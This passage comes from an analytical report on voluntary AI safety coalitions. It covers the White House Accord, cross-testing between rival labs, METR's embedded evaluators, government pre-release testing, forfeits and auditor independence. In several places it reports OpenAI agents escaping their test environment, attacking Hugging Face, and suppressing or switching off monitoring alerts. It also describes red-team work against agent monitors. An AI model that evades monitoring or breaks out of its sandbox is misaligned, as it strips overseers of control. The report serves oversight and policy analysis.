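The December deadline in the second row is for "a roadmap and timeline for implementing" the controls, according to the White House statement quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). A company could meet that deadline with a schedule that runs for years. The board review is an even weaker commitment, since a company whose committee doesn't meet in January can say that it aimed to.

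Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to the Accord. The meeting does strengthen the Accord somewhat, because its deadlines make a breach easier to detect. Before December, a company without an auditor could say it was still looking. After 31 December, journalists can ask all six companies to name their auditors, and any company without one will stand out. However, the deadlines do not change the penalty for a breach.

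In the hypothetical race introduced earlier, a developer that hurries alone gains one point more than it would by taking care. Suppose it loses 0.4 points from embarrassment when the public notices a broken promise, and that without deadlines the public would notice one breach in four. The expected loss is then 0.1. If deadlines make every breach visible, the loss rises to 0.4, which is still less than the point gained by hurrying. In practice, a missed deadline reveals only that a company has no auditor. A company can hire one on time, show it very little, and hurry as before.

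Some members also have to change more than others to meet the deadlines. Anthropic already has outside evaluators working inside the company, so it may need to do little more than name one of them. A developer without such an arrangement has to find an auditor within four weeks of the meeting. That leaves little time to negotiate serious access, which may give an advantage to auditing firms that ask for less.

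Government pressure could add a penalty that the Accord lacks. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials set up in October, has told AI laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the group must deliver a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which puts it in February 2027, soon after the last of the deadlines. The Accord says it may one day make sense to make its steps law. A company that missed the deadlines would give the officials an argument for doing so.

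Trump has resisted new safety rules and says that AI companies should police themselves, so the companies may not take the threat of legislation very seriously. If they do, the threat gives them a reason to have an auditor by the deadline and remain signatories to the Accord, but much less reason to choose an auditor who might find problems.

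## What AI developers did when asked for joint testing and outside evaluation

The White House Accord lets each company choose its auditor and decide how much that auditor sees. Some developers have accepted more scrutiny than this. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, Anthropic has given staff from a non-profit their own desks and laptops, and five companies have let a government centre test their models before release.

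### Rivals testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly released models. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini), and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the external safeguards that apply to ordinary customers, so that the tests would measure the models' own behavior.

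Anthropic and OpenAI both published unflattering results from testing each other's models. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, though it thought o3 behaved at least as well as Claude overall. OpenAI reported that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes.

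The exercise took some staff time at each company and put both at risk of embarrassment. It didn't delay any release, because the models were already on sale. Neither company had promised to repeat it, so there was no continuing commitment for either to leave.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic discussed the binding contract described earlier, which would have barred each from keeping the other's data. According to AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic*, the deal left out unreleased models. A developer could therefore have rushed a model to market and earned money from it before its rival tested it. The contract would have made carelessness easier to discover but done little to reduce the reward for releasing first.

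News reports disagree about whether the talks continued. Mint and Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, both wrote in September that the companies were negotiating. Both relied on The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, which places the idea in "the recent past", before OpenAI's security incidents. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese news brief, also relays that the companies and their lawyers held the discussions earlier in the year. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, says that the companies abandoned the deal, but he relies on a podcast's summary, which describes the reasons as unknown.

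The talks had therefore most likely lapsed by September, and there is no good evidence that the companies signed anything. If they stopped because the exposure was too great, then the terms were too demanding even for two developers that had already tested each other once. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, in July. OpenAI's managers and lawyers may have had more urgent work, in which case the failure would not be evidence about the terms.

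Ehsan describes three risks of letting a rival test a model. The rival learns where the model is weak. It could also collect the model's answers and use them to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called *distillation*. Finally, if the developer releases the model after the rival has warned of a danger, anyone harmed by the model can use the written warning in court. Elon Musk, who has proposed a similar scheme, said that the liability would be "enormous". Ehsan concludes that testing between rivals almost certainly can't remain voluntary, because a company that stays out avoids having such warnings on record.

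The first two drawbacks would have been small under the reported terms. A released model is already open to anyone who pays for it, and a tester that kept data for distillation would have broken the contract. Liability is a more serious deterrent, but it is also one of the arrangement's main benefits. A developer that accepts a rival's tests makes it harder for itself to ignore the results, much like the tied-hands signals in Fearon's model. The 2025 exercise also showed that two rivals will test each other voluntarily at least once.

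### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR more access in stages. In 2025, it asked METR to review a report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR received the draft with and without redactions, asked for further non-public evidence, and revised its review several times as Anthropic revised the report. METR reviewed another sabotage report in March 2026. Separately, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of a review of Anthropic's February risk report. The second version anticipated changes Anthropic was going to make to the public text.

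The embedded arrangement followed on 15 October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. The company instead wants evaluators to see the material and publish their reasoned conclusions.

Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, except to model architecture and the other items already described. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to colleagues who work on the risks of misbehaving models. These conversations may matter as much as the access to documents, because staff can mention problems that an outsider wouldn't know to look for.

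Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents or practices, according to the Reuters report carried by CNA. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information, which gives Anthropic a reason not to redact too freely, since readers would learn that METR thought a redaction unjustified.

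Anthropic plans three levels of access for outside evaluators, and only METR is at the top level so far. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is at this level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Middle-level evaluators will see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they can challenge. A developer could say it "works with independent evaluators" at any of these levels, so the number of evaluators is a poor measure of how much outside scrutiny it has accepted.

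Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. The access is comparable, but the authority behind it differs, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors, whereas Anthropic selected METR and could end the arrangement. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but the two companies' joint business gives it a reason to keep Anthropic happy.

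### Unwelcome findings and missing evidence

A separate METR project offers some early evidence of what Anthropic will let an outsider publish. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff on the project for eleven weeks from August to October. METR conducted about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing, staffing and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

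The resulting report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The finding was awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared the same day. In it, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

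Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes. Some investors may have welcomed news of faster progress, but few would have liked to read that an evaluator suspected a missed warning. Anthropic let METR publish both conclusions.

Anthropic did not allow METR to publish most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions about the pace of research. The project's terms let Anthropic redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

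Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger that METR was worried about. This argument is reasonable in a race, but a company could also use it to hide something embarrassing, and outsiders have to trust METR to judge whether the redactions were justified.

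Because the estimate is uncertain, readers need the missing evidence to judge how much progress has sped up. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's main measurement, based on Anthropic's version of an index of AI capabilities, put progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 times, which is hardly any change, to 2.9 times, which would mean the company is making almost three years of progress at the earlier rate in one year.

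McCandlish stressed that this project began before the embedded arrangement and is separate from it. The October terms allow narrower redactions, so METR's next reports should contain more of the evidence. If they don't, Anthropic defined the permitted categories more broadly than it seemed.

### OpenAI's four evaluators

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic by giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do.

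| Evaluator | Task | What OpenAI opens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Judge whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Selected models, some of them unreleased, with training data and records of suspicious behaviour |
| METR | Carry out separate assessments of alignment and monitoring | Its largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards |
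| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests | The tests it runs on models after their main training |
| Goodfire | Help find and correct faults as they develop | Models in the middle of training |

Depending on the task, evaluators can also see source code and saved versions of a model, and talk to the researchers who built it. In some respects, this may go further than the access Anthropic gives. An evaluator who studies a model during training might find a fault before the company has spent all the money or announced a release date.

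But these agreements are mostly for defined projects, while METR's staff at Anthropic have a general brief to assess its risks and practices. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase and says "embedded engagements" will come later, so it has only partly done what Altman promised. Goodfire's role is also closer to a consultant's than an auditor's. It will publish its findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

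OpenAI had strong outside reasons to sign. It said that the agreements would help it meet its commitments under the White House Accord. In the same week, California sued the company over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents of "loss of control", including the attack on Hugging Face. A developer facing such a lawsuit benefits from showing that it has invited scrutiny, whether or not it values outside evaluation, so OpenAI's behaviour after the lawsuit ends will be better evidence of its commitment.

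METR now evaluates both companies, which should make its findings easier to compare. This also gives each company some protection against the other withdrawing, because customers and journalists would notice if one left while METR kept working with its rival. But serving both leading developers is a lot of work for a small non-profit, and few organizations could replace METR if it fell out with either.

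### Government tests before release

The longest-running of the demanding arrangements is with the American government. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute test their models. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs to fit the administration's priorities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

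The companies give the centre access to unreleased models, which it tests for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. By May it had completed more than 40 assessments. Sharing a model this early exposes a developer's most valuable product before the developer has earned anything from it. But sharing it with the government is less threatening than letting a rival test it before release, because the government doesn't sell competing AI and no law required developers to wait for its approval.

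OpenAI and Anthropic kept their agreements through a change of president, a new name for the centre and a new set of terms. Anthropic did so while in open conflict with the rest of the government. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and two lawsuits were still unresolved when it renewed its testing deal. Anthropic stayed despite political hostility, which had helped drive American banks out of their climate alliance.

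Anthropic may have stayed because it valued the tests, and it may also have calculated that leaving would worsen a bad relationship. The day before the new agreements, reports emerged that the administration was considering a compulsory review of models before release. Companies that already took part voluntarily could hope to avoid such a rule or influence its design. The same threat could explain why three more developers joined then.

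Tom's Hardware describes the five participants as every major American developer of advanced models, but Meta was not among them.

### Sharing information and setting standards

All six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum in March 2025 signed its information-sharing agreement, which covers threats, weaknesses and worrying abilities in their models. A company that left would lose its rivals' warnings, but too few details are public for outsiders to judge how useful those warnings are.

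Three of the six now want to build something stronger. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, reports that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told a briefing in September that the three companies had been cooperating on safety for several weeks. They plan to create a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese news report, it would:

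- support outside testing of models before release;
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- define what developers must do to keep the voluntary promises they have already made;
- accredit auditors.

The third function would address the vagueness of the 2023 White House commitments. The fourth could stop developers from hiring lenient auditors if the authority set a high standard, but it could also let the companies that run the authority control who inspects them.

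The working group hasn't settled most of the important decisions, including who can join, whether the authority should test models itself, and how it would divide that work with CAISI, which some members of the group think is too small for the task. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that there is no account yet of the authority's enforcement powers. Without these details, it's impossible to tell whether members would be making a costly commitment or another pledge that requires little of them.

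The companies based their plan on FINRA, the industry body that polices American stockbrokers. But the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, and a government agency supervises it. The AI companies had wanted federal oversight too. 李 reports that a draft executive order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed the idea, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

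The first round of assessments would probably not cover Meta and many developers of freely downloadable models, though the standards could apply to their models later if those models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the authority will raise barriers to smaller competitors. One sceptic who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and politicians sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation without solving the problem.

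李 lists Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, among the candidates for the authority's scientific adviser, although the group hadn't approached everyone on its list. If she took the post while still leading METR, she would be advising a body that accredits her own organisation, which would raise a question about independence.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have not confirmed that the authority exists. OpenAI said on 15 September only that the three were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. One news aggregator describes the authority as already running, but neither report supports that, so it is best treated as a plan.

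### Who signs when the terms rise

If demanding terms put off the less committed developers, they should sign the mild accords and refuse the strict ones. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is one of the clearest tests of this. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, whose developers are expected to assess severe risks, report serious incidents and, in many cases, bring in outside evaluators.

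OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which was meant to help companies follow the AI Act. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called the copyright rules an overreach.

More of the leading companies stayed out of the Paris call of November 2026. Its signatories agreed to disclose their models' abilities and risks and to follow common technical standards, in addition to the testing, warnings and shutdowns already described. BetaKit reports that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, though the call remains open to new signatories.

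| Arrangement | What it demands | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Little | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| White House Accord, 2026 | An auditor of the company's choice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forum's information sharing, 2025 | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CAISI testing, by May 2026 | Unreleased models | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
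| EU code, 2025 | Risk assessment, reports, often outside evaluators | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris call, 2026 | Much on paper, with no clear enforcement | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Meta fits the theory of selection well, since it joined all three arrangements with light or unclear demands and none of the others. Google fits less well. It accepted the EU code and government testing, which would probably burden it more than the Paris call, so something other than the burden must have mattered to Google.

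Politics may explain why Google didn't sign the Paris call. American companies that signed it endorsed a text that their own government had not endorsed, only weeks after the president had signed an accord with them that relied on self-policing. But OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the call and the accord, so politics can't have ruled out signing. Google may also have wanted more time or objected to particular wording.

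Another possible explanation is that Meta has released many models that anyone can download. Once people have copies, Meta can't shut them down as the Paris call requires, so that promise would be harder for Meta to keep than for OpenAI, even if both were equally concerned about safety. This can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral signed even though it also publishes downloadable models.

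The law complicates the comparison further. Meta gave up an agreed way of showing that it complied with the AI Act when it refused to sign the code, but the Act still applies to it. Companies may also volunteer for what they expect to become compulsory. On 10 November 2026, Australia announced that it would legislate to make developers of advanced AI allow independent evaluation, with "significant penalties" for those that don't comply, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's summary, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). A developer that expects several governments to do the same gives up less by admitting evaluators early.

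The arrangements also date from different times. Developers decided whether to sign the EU code a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, while the embedded evaluators and the Paris call came a few months after the attack. OpenAI might have refused in 2025 the same terms it accepted in 2026.

xAI's choice among the chapters of the EU code is the closest thing to a fair comparison, because the same sponsor offered all of them at the same time and under the same law. xAI accepted the safety chapter, which is demanding for a developer of advanced models, and declined the others, so the safety duties were not what made the code unattractive to it. A coalition that bundles safety with unrelated demands may lose members that would have accepted the safety part alone. This is only one company, though, and signing a chapter doesn't show that it will comply.

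### How long members have stayed

No developer is known to have left any of these arrangements. That sounds impressive until one looks at the dates.

| Arrangement | Time in force by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| CAISI testing of OpenAI and Anthropic | A little over two years |
| Forum's information-sharing agreement | 21 months |
| EU code | About 16 months |
| CAISI testing of Google, Microsoft and xAI | Seven months |
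| METR's embedded staff at Anthropic | Seven weeks |
| OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators | A few weeks |
| Paris call | A few weeks |

Government testing has the longest record, but the five companies' time in it adds up to only about six years. Even if each company's chance of leaving in any given year were as high as one in five, there would be about a 26 per cent chance (0.8⁶) that none would have left by now. For METR's seven weeks at Anthropic, the same calculation gives 97 per cent, so the fact that Anthropic hasn't ended the arrangement is almost no evidence that it will last.

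The Forum and the EU code, which have the next longest records, are not much more informative. The Forum's members may have stayed because its agreement requires little of them, and signatories of the EU code would still be subject to the AI Act if they left. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has yet had to choose between keeping an embedded evaluator and releasing a profitable model on time.

A record of departures also omits developers that found the terms too demanding to join. OpenAI and Anthropic are not listed as having left the joint-testing contract, because they apparently never signed it. To learn whether demanding terms reduce a coalition's membership, researchers would have to count declined invitations and failed negotiations, most of which companies keep private.

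## How a broken commitment can be detected and punished

A developer can join a strict coalition and then quietly break the promises it made. To deter this, the coalition has to detect what the developer did, decide that it broke a rule, and impose a loss larger than the developer's gain.

### Detecting a breach

Voluntary arrangements already make some breaches easier to spot. Outside evaluators work with Anthropic and OpenAI, and a government centre tests five companies' models before release. But *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026) points out that developers granted access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and for one release at a time. It adds that a one-time certificate is a poor guide to a system that keeps changing. METR's staff now have continuing access to Anthropic, but Anthropic could end it.

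Sometimes a developer doesn't know it has broken a commitment. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed signs that its agents had escaped their test environment in the weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A coalition that relies on members to report their own failures will miss incidents like these, even if the members are honest.

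Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies have often disclosed breakouts by their agents weeks or months afterwards, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. In September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents, which favours openness even when their significance is uncertain, but each company still decides what to report. A coalition would need a common deadline for disclosure and someone outside the company to receive the reports.

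### Deciding that a promise was broken

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that OpenAI's own policy required. According to Fortune (2026), the policy calls for special protections when a model poses a high cybersecurity risk, to stop it from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI had put GPT-5.3-Codex in that category. It replied that the Midas Project had misread the policy, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The two sides disagreed mainly about what OpenAI had promised, so better detection wouldn't have resolved the dispute.

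The White House Accord has no tribunal for disputes over broken commitments. Each company's board committee receives the auditor's report, but the National Law Review notes that the Accord has no rule for what the committee must do about a serious problem. A coalition that wanted to punish breaches would need rules specific enough to apply, a chance for the accused developer to reply, and a neutral panel. The other members would make poor judges because some would gain if a competitor lost, and others, expecting to be accused next, might be lenient.

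### How large the forfeit must be

Let G be what a developer gains from a breach, F the forfeit, and p the chance that the coalition actually imposes it. The breach doesn't pay if

F ≥ G / p

If a breach is worth $100 million to a developer and the chance of punishment is 40%, the forfeit must be at least $250 million to deter it. If closer inspection raises the chance to 80%, $125 million is enough.

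An audit can therefore reduce the forfeit as well as put off careless developers. A burdensome rule that revealed nothing, like a sect's dress code, would leave the chance of detection at 0.4 and the forfeit at $250 million. Halving the forfeit to $125 million also helps honest members. If a developer could earn 8 per cent a year on its money elsewhere, keeping an extra $125 million in a deposit would cost it $10 million a year, so it would be better off paying anything less than that for closer inspection. A smaller forfeit also limits the damage from mistakes. If the panel wrongly punishes an honest developer once in 50 years, the developer loses an average of $5 million a year with the larger forfeit and $2.5 million with the smaller one.

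But vague rules can cancel out the benefit of a better audit, because p is the chance that a breach gets through all three steps. Suppose inspectors notice 80 per cent of breaches, but the rules are so vague that the panel upholds only half of the accusations. The chance of punishment is then back to 0.4, and the forfeit must again be $250 million.

These sums are small for the largest developers. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) cites unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annualized revenue at almost $70 billion in September. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) cites one source who said Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. If these figures are right, $250 million is less than a day and a half of revenue for either company, and $125 million is less than 17 hours.

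The gain from a breach could also be much larger than $100 million. Suppose a developer with revenue of $70 billion a year skips a month of promised tests, and the early release raises its revenue by 10% that month. Before costs, it gains about $583 million.

| Chance of punishment | Forfeit needed if the breach is worth $100 million | Share of $70 billion in annual revenue | Forfeit needed if the breach is worth $583 million |
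|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $500 million | 0.71% | $2.9 billion |
| 0.4 | $250 million | 0.36% | $1.5 billion |
| 0.8 | $125 million | 0.18% | $0.7 billion |

Even the largest forfeit in the table is about 4 per cent of such a developer's annual revenue. Forfeits stop being practical when a breach could decide the whole race. If a developer expected to gain $50 billion by cheating and had a 0.4 chance of being caught, the forfeit would have to be $125 billion, which is more than either company earns in a year. The coalition would then have to catch the breach early enough to stop the developer from profiting.

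A coalition can use the same calculation to encourage members to report their own breaches. Suppose a developer discovers that it has broken a rule by accident. If hiding the breach carries a 40 per cent chance of losing $250 million, the expected loss is $100 million, so reporting it promptly for a $20 million penalty would be cheaper. Similarly, in American aviation, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA's reporting system within ten days usually avoids a fine or suspension. The lower penalty should apply only to accidents, because a penalty that small would do little to deter deliberate breaches.

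### Penalties a coalition could use

Publicity is the easiest penalty to arrange. A coalition can publish the names of members that miss a deadline or turn away an inspector. The nuclear institute does something similar in private, by showing chief executives one another's grades. Publicity works less well when several members have misbehaved at once. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that when the state sued, OpenAI complained of being singled out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". Members that fear bad press also have a reason to hide incidents that the others need to know about.

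Expulsion takes away all the benefits of membership. In Lenox and Nash's study of four industry programmes, only those that had expelled members avoided attracting polluters. But expulsion can free the worst member from all its duties. Suppose inspections and delays cost a developer $80 million a year, while the benefits of membership have fallen to $60 million. Expulsion would leave the developer $20 million a year better off, apart from any damage to its reputation. The coalition would also no longer have inspectors in the company that most needed them. The coalition would do better to suspend the developer's benefits and votes while keeping its duties in force, or to have members agree in advance that evaluators may stay for a year or two after a member leaves. A developer could ignore either rule unless the rule was part of an enforceable contract.

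Expulsion also carries a legal risk. In 1985 the US Supreme Court ruled that a purchasing cooperative of office-supply retailers did not automatically break antitrust law by expelling a member. The court indicated that the expulsion might have automatically broken the law if the cooperative had market power or controlled something that competitors needed. The more a developer needs to belong to an AI coalition, the better the threat of expulsion works, but the more likely a court is to object to the expulsion.

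A milder option is to stop sharing information with a member that breaks the rules. Similarly, British lenders that share data about borrowers receive only the kinds of data they contribute. A coalition could apply this penalty quickly and lift it once the developer complied. But the leading developer may lose little, because it may know more than its rivals can tell it. Withholding a warning could also hurt the public. If members learn of a new way to make models help with cyberattacks, the careless developer's users most need protection. The coalition should therefore keep sending urgent warnings and withhold only less critical material, such as shared research and testing tools, though this weakens the penalty.

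Members could sign a contract with promises clear enough for a court to interpret and a fixed sum for each kind of breach, as construction contracts often have for each day a building is late. American courts generally enforce such a sum if it is a reasonable estimate of the other side's loss, but not if it is merely a punishment. The forfeit calculation is instead based on what the cheat gains and how often the coalition catches it, so a rival that suffered no measurable loss might struggle to justify $250 million. English courts can enforce a sum that exceeds the loss if it protects a legitimate interest. In 2015 Britain's Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park, although the motorist had cost the operator nothing, because the operator had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces available. A coalition could choose English law for its contract and argue that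 it has a legitimate interest in safe testing. It would still face years of litigation, and members might have to reveal secrets in court.

A deposit would let the coalition collect its money without suing. Each developer would pay a sum to an independent trustee, who would return it after a set period unless the panel found a breach. American coal companies have to post bonds before they start mining, and regulators can use the money to restore the land if a company abandons it. Some states accepted a large company's own promise to pay instead of a bond. Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody all had such promises outstanding when they went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. An AI coalition should therefore require developers to pay the money in advance. It should also set the deposit in proportion to revenue, because $250 million would be minor for OpenAI and impossible for most start-ups.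 An accused developer could still challenge the panel's decision, or argue in court that the forfeit was an unlawful penalty.

Customers and insurers could impose larger losses than the coalition itself. Visa, Mastercard and other card networks require businesses that handle card payments to follow a common security standard, and a shop that refuses can lose the ability to take cards. If banks and hospitals bought AI only from members of a coalition, a developer that left or was expelled would lose those sales. Such buyers could already ask for a certificate. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new service that combines an established security audit with quarterly tests of AI agents. But many customers will want the most capable model whether or not its maker is a member. Insurers have most influence over companies that can't operate without cover, such as nuclear utilities, and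 a developer earning tens of billions of dollars a year might bear the risk itself.

### Auditor independence

Most of these penalties depend on an auditor who is willing to report a breach. Desai warns that an auditor's independence can fail if it helped design the controls it is checking, if the developer kept the main risks out of the audit, or if the developer presses for softer conclusions. Desai recommends that auditors disclose their business ties before starting work and have others review the quality of that work. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells AI audits and could benefit from rules that favour accredited firms, but the concerns are still reasonable.

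An auditor that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. The Council on Foreign Relations compares this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued investments paid the agencies that rated them.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. In 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues reported on a field experiment that tried a different system in randomly selected factories. The researchers assigned auditors to these factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories cut their emissions. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the method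 of payment, but it is strong evidence that who appoints, pays and checks auditors can affect what companies do.

An AI coalition could copy this system by collecting fees from its members and assigning auditors itself. It would have few auditors to choose from and would have to protect what they learned. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that a single body with access to every laboratory's unreleased models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

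The auditor must also be free to tell someone outside the company about a breach. METR can do this at Anthropic, but under the White House Accord an auditor can report a serious failure to the company's board without anyone else finding out. A coalition could fix this by requiring auditors to report breaches to its panel in confidence, which would allow the panel to act without revealing trade secrets.

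The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would decide who is qualified to be an auditor, which could let those companies control who inspects them. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests funding the standards that define "safe" and "tested" entirely from outside the industry, and spending the companies' money on shared testing tools. This would make it harder for a company to weaken the standards by threatening to withdraw its funding, though a government or charity that funded them would also have some influence.

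### When the law enforces a voluntary promise

A voluntary accord may have no penalties of its own, but a company that misleads the public about keeping it can still break the law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In its best-known case of this kind, the FTC accused Facebook in 2011 of breaking its promises about users' privacy. Facebook settled without a fine but accepted an order that included regular outside assessments for 20 years. In 2019 the FTC fined it $5 billion, about 9 per cent of its revenue in the previous year, for violating the order. The same share of OpenAI's reported revenue would be over $6 billion, far more than most of the forfeits calculated above.

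But eight years passed between the settlement and the fine, and the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. A penalty that far away may do little to deter a developer in a race.

In September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. A senior official told ABC News that the agency was looking into possible unfair or deceptive acts (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Engadget reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* that the agency then subpoenaed the two companies for documents about security incidents and safeguards, and for some of their marketing materials. The marketing materials matter because a deception case depends on comparing what a company told the public with what it did. Keith (2026) reported in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic,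 OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the agency had not said whether it had found any violations.

The law on deception may discourage secret breaches, but it does nothing to stop members from leaving a coalition, because a developer that leaves openly deceives nobody. It also gives companies a reason to make fewer and vaguer promises, since it is much easier to prove that a company broke a promise to test every model for 30 days than a promise to "prioritise safety".

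California has tried to make companies' own safety policies binding. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls the state's 2025 law, SB 53, the nation's first to regulate developers of the most advanced AI models. Since January 2026, the law has required large developers to publish and follow a plan for preventing catastrophic risks, which Fortune describes as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance. The Midas Project relied on SB 53 when it accused OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex.

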